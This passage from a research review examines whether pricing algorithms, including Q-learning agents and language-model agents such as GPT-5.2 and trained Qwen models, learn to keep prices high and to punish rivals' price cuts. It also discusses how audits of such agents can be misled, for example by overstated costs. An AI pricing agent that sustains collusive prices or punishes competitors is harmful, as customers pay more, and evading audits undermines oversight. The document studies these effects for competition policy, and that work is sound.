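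The version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published in 2026 concludes that the reported collusion requires competing firms to commit to the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same moment. It argues that this much synchronization suggests an explicit cartel agreement. It sees no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out an agreement or program them with collusive intent.

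### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and his co-authors returned to the question in a 2023 article, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe it, high prices are spurious if they persist only because the agents fail to recognize what they could gain by deviating. The article classifies the collusion in the 2020 experiments as genuine because the agents retaliated after forced cuts and their prices depended on δ.

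By contrast, an agent that starts with very optimistic value estimates explores without choosing prices at random, because each price it tries turns out worse than expected and it moves on to another. The 2020 experiments included a variant like this, with random exploration turned off. It earned close to full monopoly profit, so the highest prices can be the least collusive.

Sensitivity to δ is useful but indirect evidence. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that δ also affects how quickly a Q-learning agent updates its estimates, and they suspected that this was why profits rose slightly again when δ fell below 0.35. The classification therefore relies heavily on the forced cut, which tests only one of the many ways an agent could deviate.

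### A single cut loses money, but a better plan gains

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the other ways. They trained each of their 1,024 pairs for two million periods and then turned learning off. The average price index was 0.67. When they forced one agent in each pair to cut its price for one period, the published pattern appeared again. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both prices returned to their earlier level or cycle, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 later.

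They then calculated the most profitable plan against each frozen partner, which can be done exactly because the partner's table gives a fixed response to each of the 225 situations. The best plan earned 17.5 percent more on average than the agent's actual behaviour. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already earning as much as they could, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

For a pair at the average price, a 17.5 percent gain would raise one agent's profit to about 0.38 per period. That is more than each firm earns when both charge the monopoly price, so part of the gain must come at the partner's expense. The agents had missed these gains because they stopped trying prices away from their usual path as their random experiments faded.

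A single price cut can lose money even when a longer plan would gain, because after a forced cut the agent goes back to its own learned table, which often makes it charge a low price for several more periods. The agent therefore causes part of its own loss. An agent following the best plan would instead choose each later price with the partner's response in mind. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, describes an extreme case in which agents sustain high prices entirely through "self-punishment", with rules that don't depend on the rival's actions.

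The 17.5 percent gain is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their pairs, both agents responded optimally in normal play, and that agents lost on average only 0.2 percent by responding imperfectly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation covered only single departures from the usual path, after which the agent returned to its learned table. But Calvano and colleagues say they compared each agent's strategy with its best response. If they did a full search, the two papers disagree about the facts. Training explains some of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent.

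The calculation also assumes that the deviating firm knows the rival's whole Q-table and that the rival never learns from being exploited. It shows how far the pairs are from equilibrium, but a real competitor would probably gain less from deviating.

### Why prices come back

The recovery after a price cut is weaker evidence of forgiveness than it looks. Once the two agents' Q-tables are frozen, each pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible price pairs, so prices must eventually settle or cycle wherever they start. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, every starting point led to the same price pair or cycle, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92 percent of their pairs of agents, and took it as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

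To see how much training contributed to prices returning after a forced cut, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the agents' Q-tables with random values. Prices still returned in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs, but took 14 periods instead of 5. Training therefore makes the return faster and more reliable, although prices also often return by chance.

This weakens the argument from overshooting as well. A lookup table can jump from any price to any other, so it can overshoot its resting point, which a system that returns smoothly wouldn't do. In the example that Calvano and colleagues mapped in detail, prices that started anywhere other than the resting point first fell and then climbed back.

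The agents also handled real punishment badly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each agent with a program that played a grim trigger and started at a high price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents undercut it, and cooperation never resumed. The researchers could write both a forgiving punishment rule and a grim trigger into a lookup table of the same size as the agents', so the table was not the obstacle.

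### Agents that meet strangers

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, the average price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when the two agents had settled on the same price with their original partners, so the agents had evidently learned strategies specific to those partners.

Calvano and colleagues had tried a similar test in which the agents kept learning. The agents' share of the monopolist's extra profit dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. If a regulator broke up a pair of colluding algorithms, for instance by requiring one firm to retrain its software, prices might fall only temporarily. They could still stay lower for a long time, because relearning took tens of thousands of periods, and at one price change an hour, 10,000 periods is more than a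 year.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion here is a convention between two paired agents rather than a strategy that either agent has on its own. Collusion collapsed when agents were paired with strangers, which supports this conclusion but doesn't show that punishment was absent within the original pairs. Human cartels also depend on members who understand each other, and threats can support a convention. The profitable plans are better evidence against enforcement because they show what each agent could have gained from its own partner.

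### A faster algorithm with weaker results

The agents in Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) learn differently. They use soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses the price. The agents can charge any price within a range, and what they learn about one price also changes their estimates for nearby prices. Frick trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 periods each, or about six years of hourly pricing.

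Frick then forced each agent to make the most profitable one-period cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of these tests (the paper's abstract gives this as a share of simulations). In those cases the rival retaliated, and both prices then rose gradually. In one pair that Frick mapped in detail, prices returned to the high level after small cuts but settled near the competitive level after larger ones. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs couldn't have responded this way because they had only one possible long-run outcome.

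The 36 percent is not strong evidence of punishment by itself, because the figure was 41 percent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A cut gains almost nothing at those prices, so even a small unfavourable response makes it unprofitable.

Frick adds that the profitable cuts usually raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. One would expect gains of about that size even without punishment. The agents captured about 30 percent of the monopolist's extra profit on average, which corresponds to both charging about 1.56. From there, the best one-period cut raises profit by 0.9 percent for that period. Frick averages gains over 100 periods, so the measured gain would be only 0.009 percent even if the rival never responded. The 30 percent is also below Frick's 40 percent benchmark for random pricing.

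| | Calvano and colleagues | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Frick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Lookup table, 15 prices | Lookup table, 15 prices | Neural networks, any price in a range |
| Pairs | 1,000 | 1,024 | 100 |
| Training | Until stable | 2 million periods | 50,000 periods |
| One-period cuts that don't pay | Over 95% | 92% | 36% |
| Best responses | Both agents, in about half of pairs | 6% of agents | Not computed |
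| With a new partner | Profit gain falls from 85% to 20% | Price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 | Not tested |

The two papers reach opposite conclusions because they set different standards. Frick presents the result as evidence that agents can learn to punish, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso present theirs as evidence that they don't, even though the Q-learning agents did far better on the one test that both papers ran. Frick describes an agent that passes the one-period test as playing a best response, and by that standard most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents would pass too. Frick also tested longer price cuts, and 83 percent of the cuts that were unprofitable for one period were also unprofitable when repeated for five. But a five-period cut to a fixed price is still much simpler than the best possible plan.

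The difference between 92 and 36 percent probably comes from the algorithms. Frick's agents had far less training and reached lower prices, so they had less to lose from a price war. They also learned to maximize average profit without discounting, so the profit lost in a brief price war hardly mattered. Their performance against an exact best response is hard to predict. A neural network can generalize to prices it has rarely tried, so it might make fewer exploitable mistakes than a partly trained Q-table, or different ones.

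### What a sound test needs

A sound test has to force each agent in turn to change its price, since in den Boer and colleagues' example only one of the two firms ever punishes. It also needs price rises, and cuts of different sizes and lengths. Den Boer and colleagues ask for permanent changes in both directions. A permanent cut shows whether the rival would eventually accept a lower price, which a one-period cut can't show.

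Under ordinary competition in this market, a firm maximizing its current profit would change its price by about 0.4 times a rival's price change, in the same direction. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was 0.04 or 0.35, a response of about six times the smallest cut and 0.7 times the largest. Even the smaller ratio is above 0.4, which counts in favour of the punishment reading. The response to a price rise is odd by the same baseline. A firm maximizing its current profit would respond to a rise of 0.15 by raising its own price by about 0.06, but the Q-learning agents lowered theirs by 0.27.

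Punishment protects the high price only if it makes even the best available deviation unprofitable, so the test should include an exact best response wherever the agent's rule is simple enough to compute one. For a neural network or a language model, researchers could train a new agent against the frozen one and see how much it earns. If the new agent finds a profitable deviation, the price isn't an equilibrium, but if it finds none, the price still may not be one, because a better learner might have succeeded.

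Finally, the agent should face unfamiliar partners, including simple programs that always punish or never punish. An authority that subpoenas one firm's software may not have the rival's, and would then have to test the firm's software against a substitute. If the software is a Q-learning agent like these, the authority would probably see nearly competitive prices in the test and could wrongly clear a firm whose customers are paying far more.

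## High prices that no one enforces

Some pricing algorithms can't retaliate, because they don't see their rivals' prices or don't remember them. Once such an algorithm stops learning, its reciprocity is zero, since its price can't depend on what the rival just did. Yet pairs of these algorithms can settle on prices well above the competitive level. A low reciprocity score therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe to use in a market.

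### Two learners with no memory

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learning agents that keep one value estimate per action and no record of past moves. Two of them play a dilemma in which each has $2 and can invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. At $g$ = 1.8, each gets 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. A player who keeps the money while the other invests gets 3.8, and the lone investor gets 1.8. Keeping the money is always better, but the agents mostly invest, in a repeating cycle:

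1. While both cooperate, each agent's estimate for cooperating stays high. Its occasional random defections earn 3.8, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises.
2. One agent's estimate for defecting eventually overtakes the other estimate, and it starts to defect. Cooperating now earns its partner only 1.8, so the partner soon defects too.
3. Both now get 2. Each agent's estimate for defecting falls quickly, because it updates that estimate in almost every round.
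4. The estimate for cooperating barely moves, because the agents now rarely cooperate. It still reflects the rounds in which both did. It soon becomes the higher of the two again, and both agents return to cooperation at nearly the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It depends on how rarely the agents experiment. In their continuous-time approximation, which assumes that both agents start with the same estimates, the cooperative outcome disappears once the share of random moves reaches

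$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

This threshold is 18 percent at $g$ = 1.2 and 67 percent at $g$ = 1.8, while most experiments use 10 percent or less. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates, some of which still lead to lasting defection. When cooperation takes hold at $g$ = 1.8 with 10 percent random moves, the formula implies the agents prefer it about 99 percent of the time.

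To an outside observer, the cycle looks like Green and Porter's cartel, with long stretches of cooperation and short price wars. It could also mislead anyone who measures reciprocity from a record of play, because the two agents' moves rise and fall together. Each agent seems to reciprocate, although neither has a rule for doing so.

Coupling also occurs in markets. Banchio and Mantegazza report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found high prices in simulations of Q-learning agents that sold identical goods, when each agent updated only the estimate for the price it had just charged. Prices became competitive when the agents also worked out what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this kind of updating prevents coupling, because the estimate for the high price then falls during a price war too. Abada and Lambin also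 found high prices among agents that explored too little.

In another simulation, Banchio and Mantegazza had two advertisers choose which of three search keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was always the better choice for each advertiser, but in 18 of 50 runs each learned not to bid on the other's brand name, which doubled their profits.

### Algorithms that ignore their rivals

*Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies firms whose algorithms behave as if they had no competitors. Such algorithms may be common. The paper cites an estimate from Amazon data that only 2.4 percent of sellers used pricing algorithms that took competitors' prices into account.

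In its basic form, the algorithm scores each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where $t$ is the current period and $n$ is the number of times the firm has tried that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. A real monopolist using this method would reliably find its best price.

In the simulated market, the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. Two such firms ended up at the competitive price when random noise in profits was large and at the monopoly price when it was small. With little noise, two identical algorithms that have tried the same prices earn nearly the same profits, so they tend to try the same price next. The two prices ended within a cent of each other in 3 percent of runs in the noisiest markets and 69 percent in the least noisy.

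Each firm's experiments then lead it to misjudge which price is more profitable. It earns 0.144 per period when both charge 0.40 and 0.192 when both charge 0.80, so the higher price looks better. It would earn 0.256 if it charged 0.53 while its rival stayed at 0.80, but it rarely sees this because the rival's price moves with its own.

When the firms instead chose a random price 1 percent of the time, and otherwise the one with the best average profit, prices were competitive at every noise level. One percent is enough here, though 10 percent isn't enough to stop coupling. This is probably because these firms average all their past results for each price, so a new result counts for more if they have rarely tried that price. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents give every new result the same weight, which leaves their estimates for rarely used actions out of date.

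### A learner and a seller that never reacts

These high prices depend on mistakes, because a better algorithm would find that undercutting is profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina et al., 2024) shows that two sellers who are both optimising can also reach high prices.

Two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make. The customer buys from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1, so the competitive price is close to 0. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over a long game earns about as much per period as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The second seller draws its price from the same distribution in every period, whatever the first seller does.

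Suppose the second seller picks prices uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The learner earns the most by charging about 0.50, which wins the sale half the time, and the customer pays about 0.38 on average. The second seller can earn more by drawing its prices from a distribution that gives the learner almost the same profit at every price from about 0.37 up, but slightly more at the top. The learner then settles on a price close to 1. The second seller undercuts it about 63 percent of the time, each earns about 0.37 per period on average, and the customer pays about 0.74.

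A stricter standard, called no swap regret, requires that the learner also couldn't have gained by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it used that price. If the learner's algorithm meets this standard, neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues see this as a counterexample to the view that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise.

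The prices still depend on a response. The second seller could earn almost 1 per period by always charging slightly less than the learner, but the learner would adjust and the gain would disappear. The learner's response enforces the prices in the sense that it makes undercutting unprofitable, but the learner is only looking for its own best price. A ban on threats wouldn't cover this, since the learner doesn't punish and the other seller doesn't react at all.

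### A randomised experiment on partners

If coupling raises prices, prices should depend on whether two learners keep meeting. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested this in Calvano and colleagues' market with four agents at a time. Each agent combined a small language model with a Q-learning table, and the table in effect set the price. The researchers randomised whether agents kept the same partner or were reshuffled about every 50 rounds, whether they saw their rival's prices, and whether they could send messages. They ran each of the eight combinations five times for 8,000 rounds, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before the first of these runs.

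The table shows the effect of keeping the same partner, except in the third row, which compares the profits agents earn with a new partner to those they earn with their usual one. Profit is measured as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, averaged over training | +0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Registered |
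| Rival's response to a forced cut, beyond the best-response baseline | +1.5 | −1.5 to 4.8 | Registered, inconclusive |
| Profit after swapping trained partners | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 | Registered |
| Price index | +0.17 | 0.12 to 0.22 | Afterwards |
| Profit at the end of training, rival's prices hidden | +0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 | Afterwards |
| Profit at the end of training, rival's prices visible | +0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 | Afterwards |

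Profit was higher with a permanent partner in all twenty paired comparisons. The messages made no apparent difference. In a check on one set of runs, the agents wrote the same sentence whatever the market showed.

The hidden-price result matters most here, because agents whose tables don't contain the rival's price can't respond to a cut. In these runs, agents charged an average of 1.66 with a permanent partner and 1.58 when reshuffled, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. Arslan and colleagues separated out these runs only after the fact, but the difference was positive in all ten comparisons. Part of the difference came from reshuffled agents lowering their prices. Both groups started at a profit share of 0.39, about what random pricing earns, and the share rose to 0.53 for agents with permanent partners and fell to 0.23 for reshuffled agents.

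The test of punishment was weak. It had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers cared about, and 43 percent of the forced cuts were too small to register in the rival's table. So the experiment doesn't rule out that agents with visible prices learned to punish. The best-response baseline matters because ordinary competition explained between a third and a half of the response to the cuts that the rival could see.

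The evidence that coupling causes the effect is mixed. In exploratory runs with a plain Q-learning agent, the effect appeared in all 25 new sets of runs, and it vanished with only two agents, where reshuffling can't change anyone's partner. It also vanished when agents updated every price at once, as the coupling theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that prices would then fall to near the competitive level, and they didn't. Alternatively, an agent with several partners may learn to respond to their average behaviour, which is more competitive.

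Arslan and colleagues also tested untrained language models in another exploratory extension. When the prompt left out the rival's price, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a profit share of 0.46 with a permanent partner and 0.08 when re-paired every round. A 14-billion-parameter version had shares of 0.73 and 0.19. Mistral and OLMo models priced high either way. These results don't rule out retaliation, because a model could work out the rival's price from its own sales.

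### Whether this is collusion

Calvano and colleagues, following Harrington, would say that high prices without enforcement aren't collusion, because nobody is being deterred from cutting prices. Arslan and colleagues accept this for their hidden-price results and don't claim that such pricing is unlawful. In practice, the narrow definition gives firms a specific thing to avoid and doesn't treat a badly designed algorithm as a conspiracy. It also singles out the more durable prices, which are those backed by punishment. In the hidden-price runs with permanent partners, from 80 percent of the starting points tested, a moderate price cut would have raised profit immediately and drawn no response.

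Banchio and Mantegazza call coupling a form of collusion because its results look the same as those of a cartel with imperfect monitoring. Customers also pay the same high price whether or not anyone enforces it. In Arslan and colleagues' runs with hidden prices and no messages, consumer surplus late in training was 0.54 with permanent partners and 0.63 with reshuffled partners, compared with 0.72 at competitive prices.

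The narrow definition seems right for deciding whether a firm has done something wrong, but it is a poor way to decide which markets need attention. High prices that no one enforces can last if no seller tries a profitable price cut, and the example of the learner and the seller that never reacts shows that sometimes no seller can profit by changing its algorithm.

### Why the remedies differ

If retaliation keeps prices high, a regulator can try to stop firms from retaliating or make price cuts harder for rivals to see. Neither measure helps if the agents already ignore each other. Coupled learners need better information about the prices they aren't charging, either from more random experiments or from updating all their estimates at once. Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that an auction operator could tell bidders afterwards what other bids would have earned, and note that Google already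 reports the minimum bid that would have won. But such feedback can reveal what rivals did, and a cartel needs that information to detect cheating.

In exploratory runs of a million rounds, Arslan and colleagues' plain Q-learning agents ended with these profit shares:

| | Same partner | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's prices visible | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Rival's prices hidden | 0.68 | −0.09 |

Hiding prices and reshuffling partners each lowered profits somewhat, but only doing both brought them down to about the competitive level. A platform could do both if it decides which sellers face each other. Reshuffling isn't possible for two petrol stations on the same road, because each will keep the same rival.

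An audit that ignores motives could cover both cases. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes testing a seller's records for calibrated regret, which is roughly how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. A cartel member that passes up profitable price cuts fails the test, and so does a coupled learner that hasn't noticed them. The seller that never reacts would also fail, since it could have undercut the learner every time.

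The audit depends on knowing the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning agents charging high prices could pass the audit if the auditor allowed for costs well above the real ones. In the logit duopoly, a firm charging the monopoly price would look perfectly competitive to an auditor who accepted a unit cost of 1.53 instead of the true 1.00.

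## Whether language-model pricing agents punish price cuts

Two language-model agents may keep prices high because each deters the other from cutting them, or because neither has tried a cut. Researchers can't read a language model's strategy from a lookup table, so they have relied on the prices the agents charge, the notes they write and, most recently, how they respond when one agent is forced to cut its price. These responses show much less punishment than the prices and notes suggested.

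### Two prompts and two price levels

Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 for their main experiment because it priced best when it was the only seller in a market. They then ran 42 duopolies of 300 periods each, half with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 also warned against actions that undermine profitability. P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and stated that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units.

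Over the last 50 periods, pairs with P2 charged 1.69 on average, or 0.48 on the price index, and captured about 55 percent of the monopolist's extra profit. Pairs with P1 charged substantially more, in some runs above the monopoly price of 1.92, and earned close to the monopoly profit. P1 agents consistently answered yes when the researchers asked them whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, so they already had the information in P2.

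Fish and colleagues also paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent. Both priced above the competitive level, but the P2 agent charged less than the P1 agent and earned more. The P1 agent charged less than it did against another P1 agent.

### What the prices and notes suggest

To look for punishment, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on its own last price and its rival's:

$$p_{i,t} = \text{constant} + \gamma\,p_{i,t-1} + \beta\,p_{j,t-1}$$

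A positive β means that an agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less. The estimate was 0.103 with P1 and 0.022 with P2, but the P2 estimate was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Prices were also stickier with P1 (γ was 0.484, compared with 0.280 with P2), so a response faded more slowly. Fish and colleagues read these results as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that is steeper under P1, the prompt with higher prices.

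These numbers are small next to the best-response baseline of about 0.4. If a rival lowers its price and keeps it there, the equation implies a total response of β/(1 − γ), which is 0.20 with P1 and 0.03 with P2. So the regression gives no sign that the agents responded more strongly than an ordinary competitor would. They may have ignored the many small price changes in the data and would have responded much more strongly to a large cut, but a regression on observed prices can't show that. Tran and Yu found a coefficient of 0.21 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, after telling it to consider only the current period, which gives an agent no reason to punish a rival.

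The agents' notes provide a second piece of evidence. Fish and colleagues went back to the early periods of each run, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had it choose its price again. Across 3,024 trials, the agent's price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run, or about 4 percent of the monopoly markup. The increase was larger with P2 (0.058) than with P1 (0.020), perhaps because P1 agents were already wary of price wars. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers erased the other notes in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why the price rose in one and fell in the other.

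The notes therefore affect the price. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The experiment also tests only the fear of retaliation, so it doesn't show whether the agents would retaliate. Two agents could both avoid price cuts for fear of a price war that neither would start.

### Newer models

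In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran P1 again with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 43 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The finding of high prices therefore extends to a much more capable model. The rerun didn't include P2, the regression or the implanted notes, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 responds to the wording in the same way or whether it punishes price cuts.

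High prices didn't carry over to every model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison of P1 and P2 with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, before testing remedies. P1 again led to higher prices and profits than P2, but only 76 percent of P1 runs ended above the competitive price, and about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With P2, the average price was below the competitive level, and 29 percent of runs ended above it. The two firms' prices were usually close, whether high or low, which could reflect either matching or ordinary competition.

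### Forcing a cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu adapted for language models the forced-deviation test that Calvano and colleagues had used on Q-learning agents. Language models answer partly at random, so a rival's price might change after a forced cut for reasons unrelated to the cut. Tran and Yu therefore compared two versions of the same market.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81. Tran and Yu copy the market, including the agents' histories and notes, and in the copy they replace one agent's next price with 1.63, a 10 percent cut. Both versions continue with the same random draws. If the rival charges 1.81 in the original and 1.63 in the copy, its response is 1, meaning it matched the full cut. They count the response as enforcement if it is above the best-response baseline and the cut doesn't raise the profit of the agent that made it.

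The researchers first checked that the test detects agents known to punish price cuts. Q-learning agents lowered their prices by 1.3 times the cut. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, lowered its price by 1.72 times the cut when instructed to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a period at the competitive price. In both cases the cut lost money. The researchers also compared pairs of copies without forcing a cut. Models run on the researchers' own servers gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of calls, but models accessed through OpenAI's service did so in only 23 to 45 percent, which makes their results noisier.

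Of nine models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Qwen3-32B also lowered its price after a cut by more than the baseline, but it did the same when told to consider only the current period, so its response probably wasn't meant to deter future cuts.

GPT-5.2, run with P1 at high reasoning effort, matched a 10 percent price cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01 against a baseline of 0.37. A version told to consider only the current period did not. The profit measurements were too noisy to show whether the cut was profitable, so the punishment has to be judged by the size of the response. It looks strong enough to make the cut unprofitable, since by the logit formula one period of exact matching does so for a 10 percent cut from the monopoly price at any δ above about 0.68.

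Yet GPT-5.2, the one prompted model that punished price cuts, reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Of the others, one settled above the monopoly price, one had unequal prices, two settled at low prices, and two still had falling prices when they ended after 100 periods. Average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Deterred agents and enforcing agents

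Tran and Yu then trained small language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, to see where punishment might come from. The training method, GRPO, runs eight sessions in parallel and makes the model more likely to repeat answers that earned more than the group's average. Each answer was also credited with profits from later periods, using a discount factor of 0.9, so the model could in principle learn that punishing now raises profits later.

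The researchers used three kinds of training partner:

- A copy of the same model.
- A tit-for-tat program that opened at the monopoly price.
- A cheater that normally charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. It would stop cheating for ten periods only if the model answered with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheater's own.

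After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself and forced a 10 percent price cut. The table shows the first training run of each kind. Profit is relative to the competitive level. The last column gives the gain from the cut over nine periods as a fraction of one period's competitive profit.

| Training partner | Price with a copy | Profit | Response to the cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
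| Copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The agent trained against its own copy learned to charge cost plus 0.50 and ignore its rival. Cutting that price loses money even if the rival doesn't respond, because the price is already close to the competitive one. Since a cut can be unprofitable without any punishment, the test requires both an unprofitable cut and a response above the baseline.

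The agent trained against tit-for-tat learned to keep its price high because cuts had cost it money. But its partner never cut first, so the agent never had to respond to a cut. When it was paired with a copy of itself, both kept their prices high as if the other would retaliate against a cut, though neither would have. Tran and Yu call such agents deterred, and all three training runs against tit-for-tat produced them.

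The agent trained against the cheater learned to play tit-for-tat, but to exploit the cheater rather than discipline it. The cheater often returned to the monopoly price right after cheating, so an agent that copied its low price one period late would undercut it and win customers. Two copies of this agent punish each other's price cuts as a by-product. The same agent trained without credit for later profits didn't learn tit-for-tat, and it priced at about the competitive level and followed cuts by only 0.03.

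A competition authority that saw only prices and profits couldn't tell the second pair in the table from the third. Both pairs charged twice their unit cost in nearly every period, so a regression like Fish and colleagues' would have no variation to use. The forced cut could distinguish the two kinds of agent even when Tran and Yu put one of each in the same market. The agent trained against the cheater matched its rival's cut, so the cut lost money, while the agent trained against tit-for-tat ignored its rival's cut, which made money as a result.

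### How fragile the enforcement is

Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheater nine times with different random seeds. In seven of the nine runs, copies of the resulting agent held a high price. In four of those seven, a firm that cut its price by 10 percent lost money, though only narrowly in two of them. In the other three, the copies took turns at the lower price, as two tit-for-tat players do after a slip, and the firm that had cut first came out ahead. In the remaining two runs, prices mostly ended up at or below cost. In one, the copies kept undercutting each other. In the other, one copy occasionally charged its unit cost for no apparent reason, its partner matched the price, and both often stayed there. With only nine runs, the true rate at which training produces agents that make a price cut unprofitable could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

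Like tit-for-tat, the enforcing pairs were weak against small price cuts. In the first run, cuts of up to 5 percent raised the cutter's profit, while cuts of 20 percent reduced it sharply. This is partly because the agents charged 2.00, which is above the monopoly price, so both firms earn more if both cut slightly. A firm that cuts its price by 10 percent from 2.00 gains 0.395 of a period's competitive profit, then loses 0.434 if its rival copies the cut for one period. Exact tit-for-tat therefore deters the cut only if δ is above 0.91. Enforcement would be stronger at the monopoly price, where the threshold is 0.68.

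Enforcement also depended on the model and the training method. Among nine agents based on other small models, three enforced high prices when playing against copies of themselves. All three agents trained with a different algorithm, PPO, also did so, though one only narrowly. Further training against its own copy weakened the first enforcing agent's response to price cuts until a 10 percent cut was slightly profitable. A firm that trained its agent only against copies would have had little reason to expect it to punish price cuts.

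### Why the agents never learned to start a price war

The best plan against the cheater was to answer each cheat with a price war. This would have earned 5 percent more than matching the cheats, but no language model learned it without help. GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries, and each of the nine Qwen3-0.6B agents tried a price war just 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. Larger untrained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, tried it no more often. Q-learning agents, which try every price at random, learned to answer with a price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed thirty times as much experience.

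To check that this was the obstacle, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a cheat with a price war and rewarded the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to start price wars, and came to do so in 30 to 58 percent of its own responses. When they forced the same wars but left them out of the training update, the model didn't learn to start them.

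Most of the agents used the new punishment only in situations like those in training. Two started a full price war after a 20 percent cut from the monopoly price, where the cheater had always started in training. They only matched a 20 percent cut from 2.00, the price their copies had settled on. A third retaliated harshly in period 3 and mildly in period 51, apparently because training sessions had lasted 16 periods and the prompt showed the period number. Only one agent punished cuts of every size in every situation. An auditor who tested any of the others at a single starting price in a single period could easily misjudge whether it punishes price cuts.

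The models were small and trained for at most a few hundred rounds, so the results don't show what a large firm could train. But they suggest that a language model, unlike a Q-learning agent, starts with habits, and that training mostly selects among them.

### Prices copied from the prompt

One of those habits is to rely on incidental numbers in the prompt. Tran and Yu tested for this by changing the currency so that every cost and price was ten times larger. This doesn't affect the economics, so a strategic agent should multiply its price by ten. But changing the currency shifted the price index in six of seven tests of prompted open-weight agents. The agent that had learned to charge cost plus 0.50 still added 0.50 when its cost was 10, even though the competitive markup was now 4.73. Fish and colleagues had anticipated such effects and varied the currency across their runs.

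Tran and Yu also added a line to the prompt giving a "reference price" of 1.34, with no explanation. This lowered the median price of untrained Qwen3-0.6B from 8.60 to 1.55, and the model opened at exactly 1.34 in about half of its sessions. Sixteen of 19 trained agents opened at 1.34 at least 97 percent of the time, and twelve then stayed there almost throughout. These included agents that had previously held prices at 2.00 and enforced them. An unexplained number in the prompt can therefore override a price that an agent learned to defend in training.

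The same weakness can produce a false sign of collusion. Tran and Yu also tested models in a market where two traders with private information each decide how much of an asset to buy or sell. Large orders move the price against both traders, so a cartel would trade less. Pairs of Qwen3-8B agents hardly changed the size of their orders between thin and deep markets, so they looked far more competitive than the competitive benchmark in a thin market and more collusive than a cartel in a deep one. GPT-5.5 adjusted its orders and stayed close to the competitive level in both. None of the prompted models they tested in this market punished a rival for trading more unless its instructions told it to.

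### What agents write and what they do

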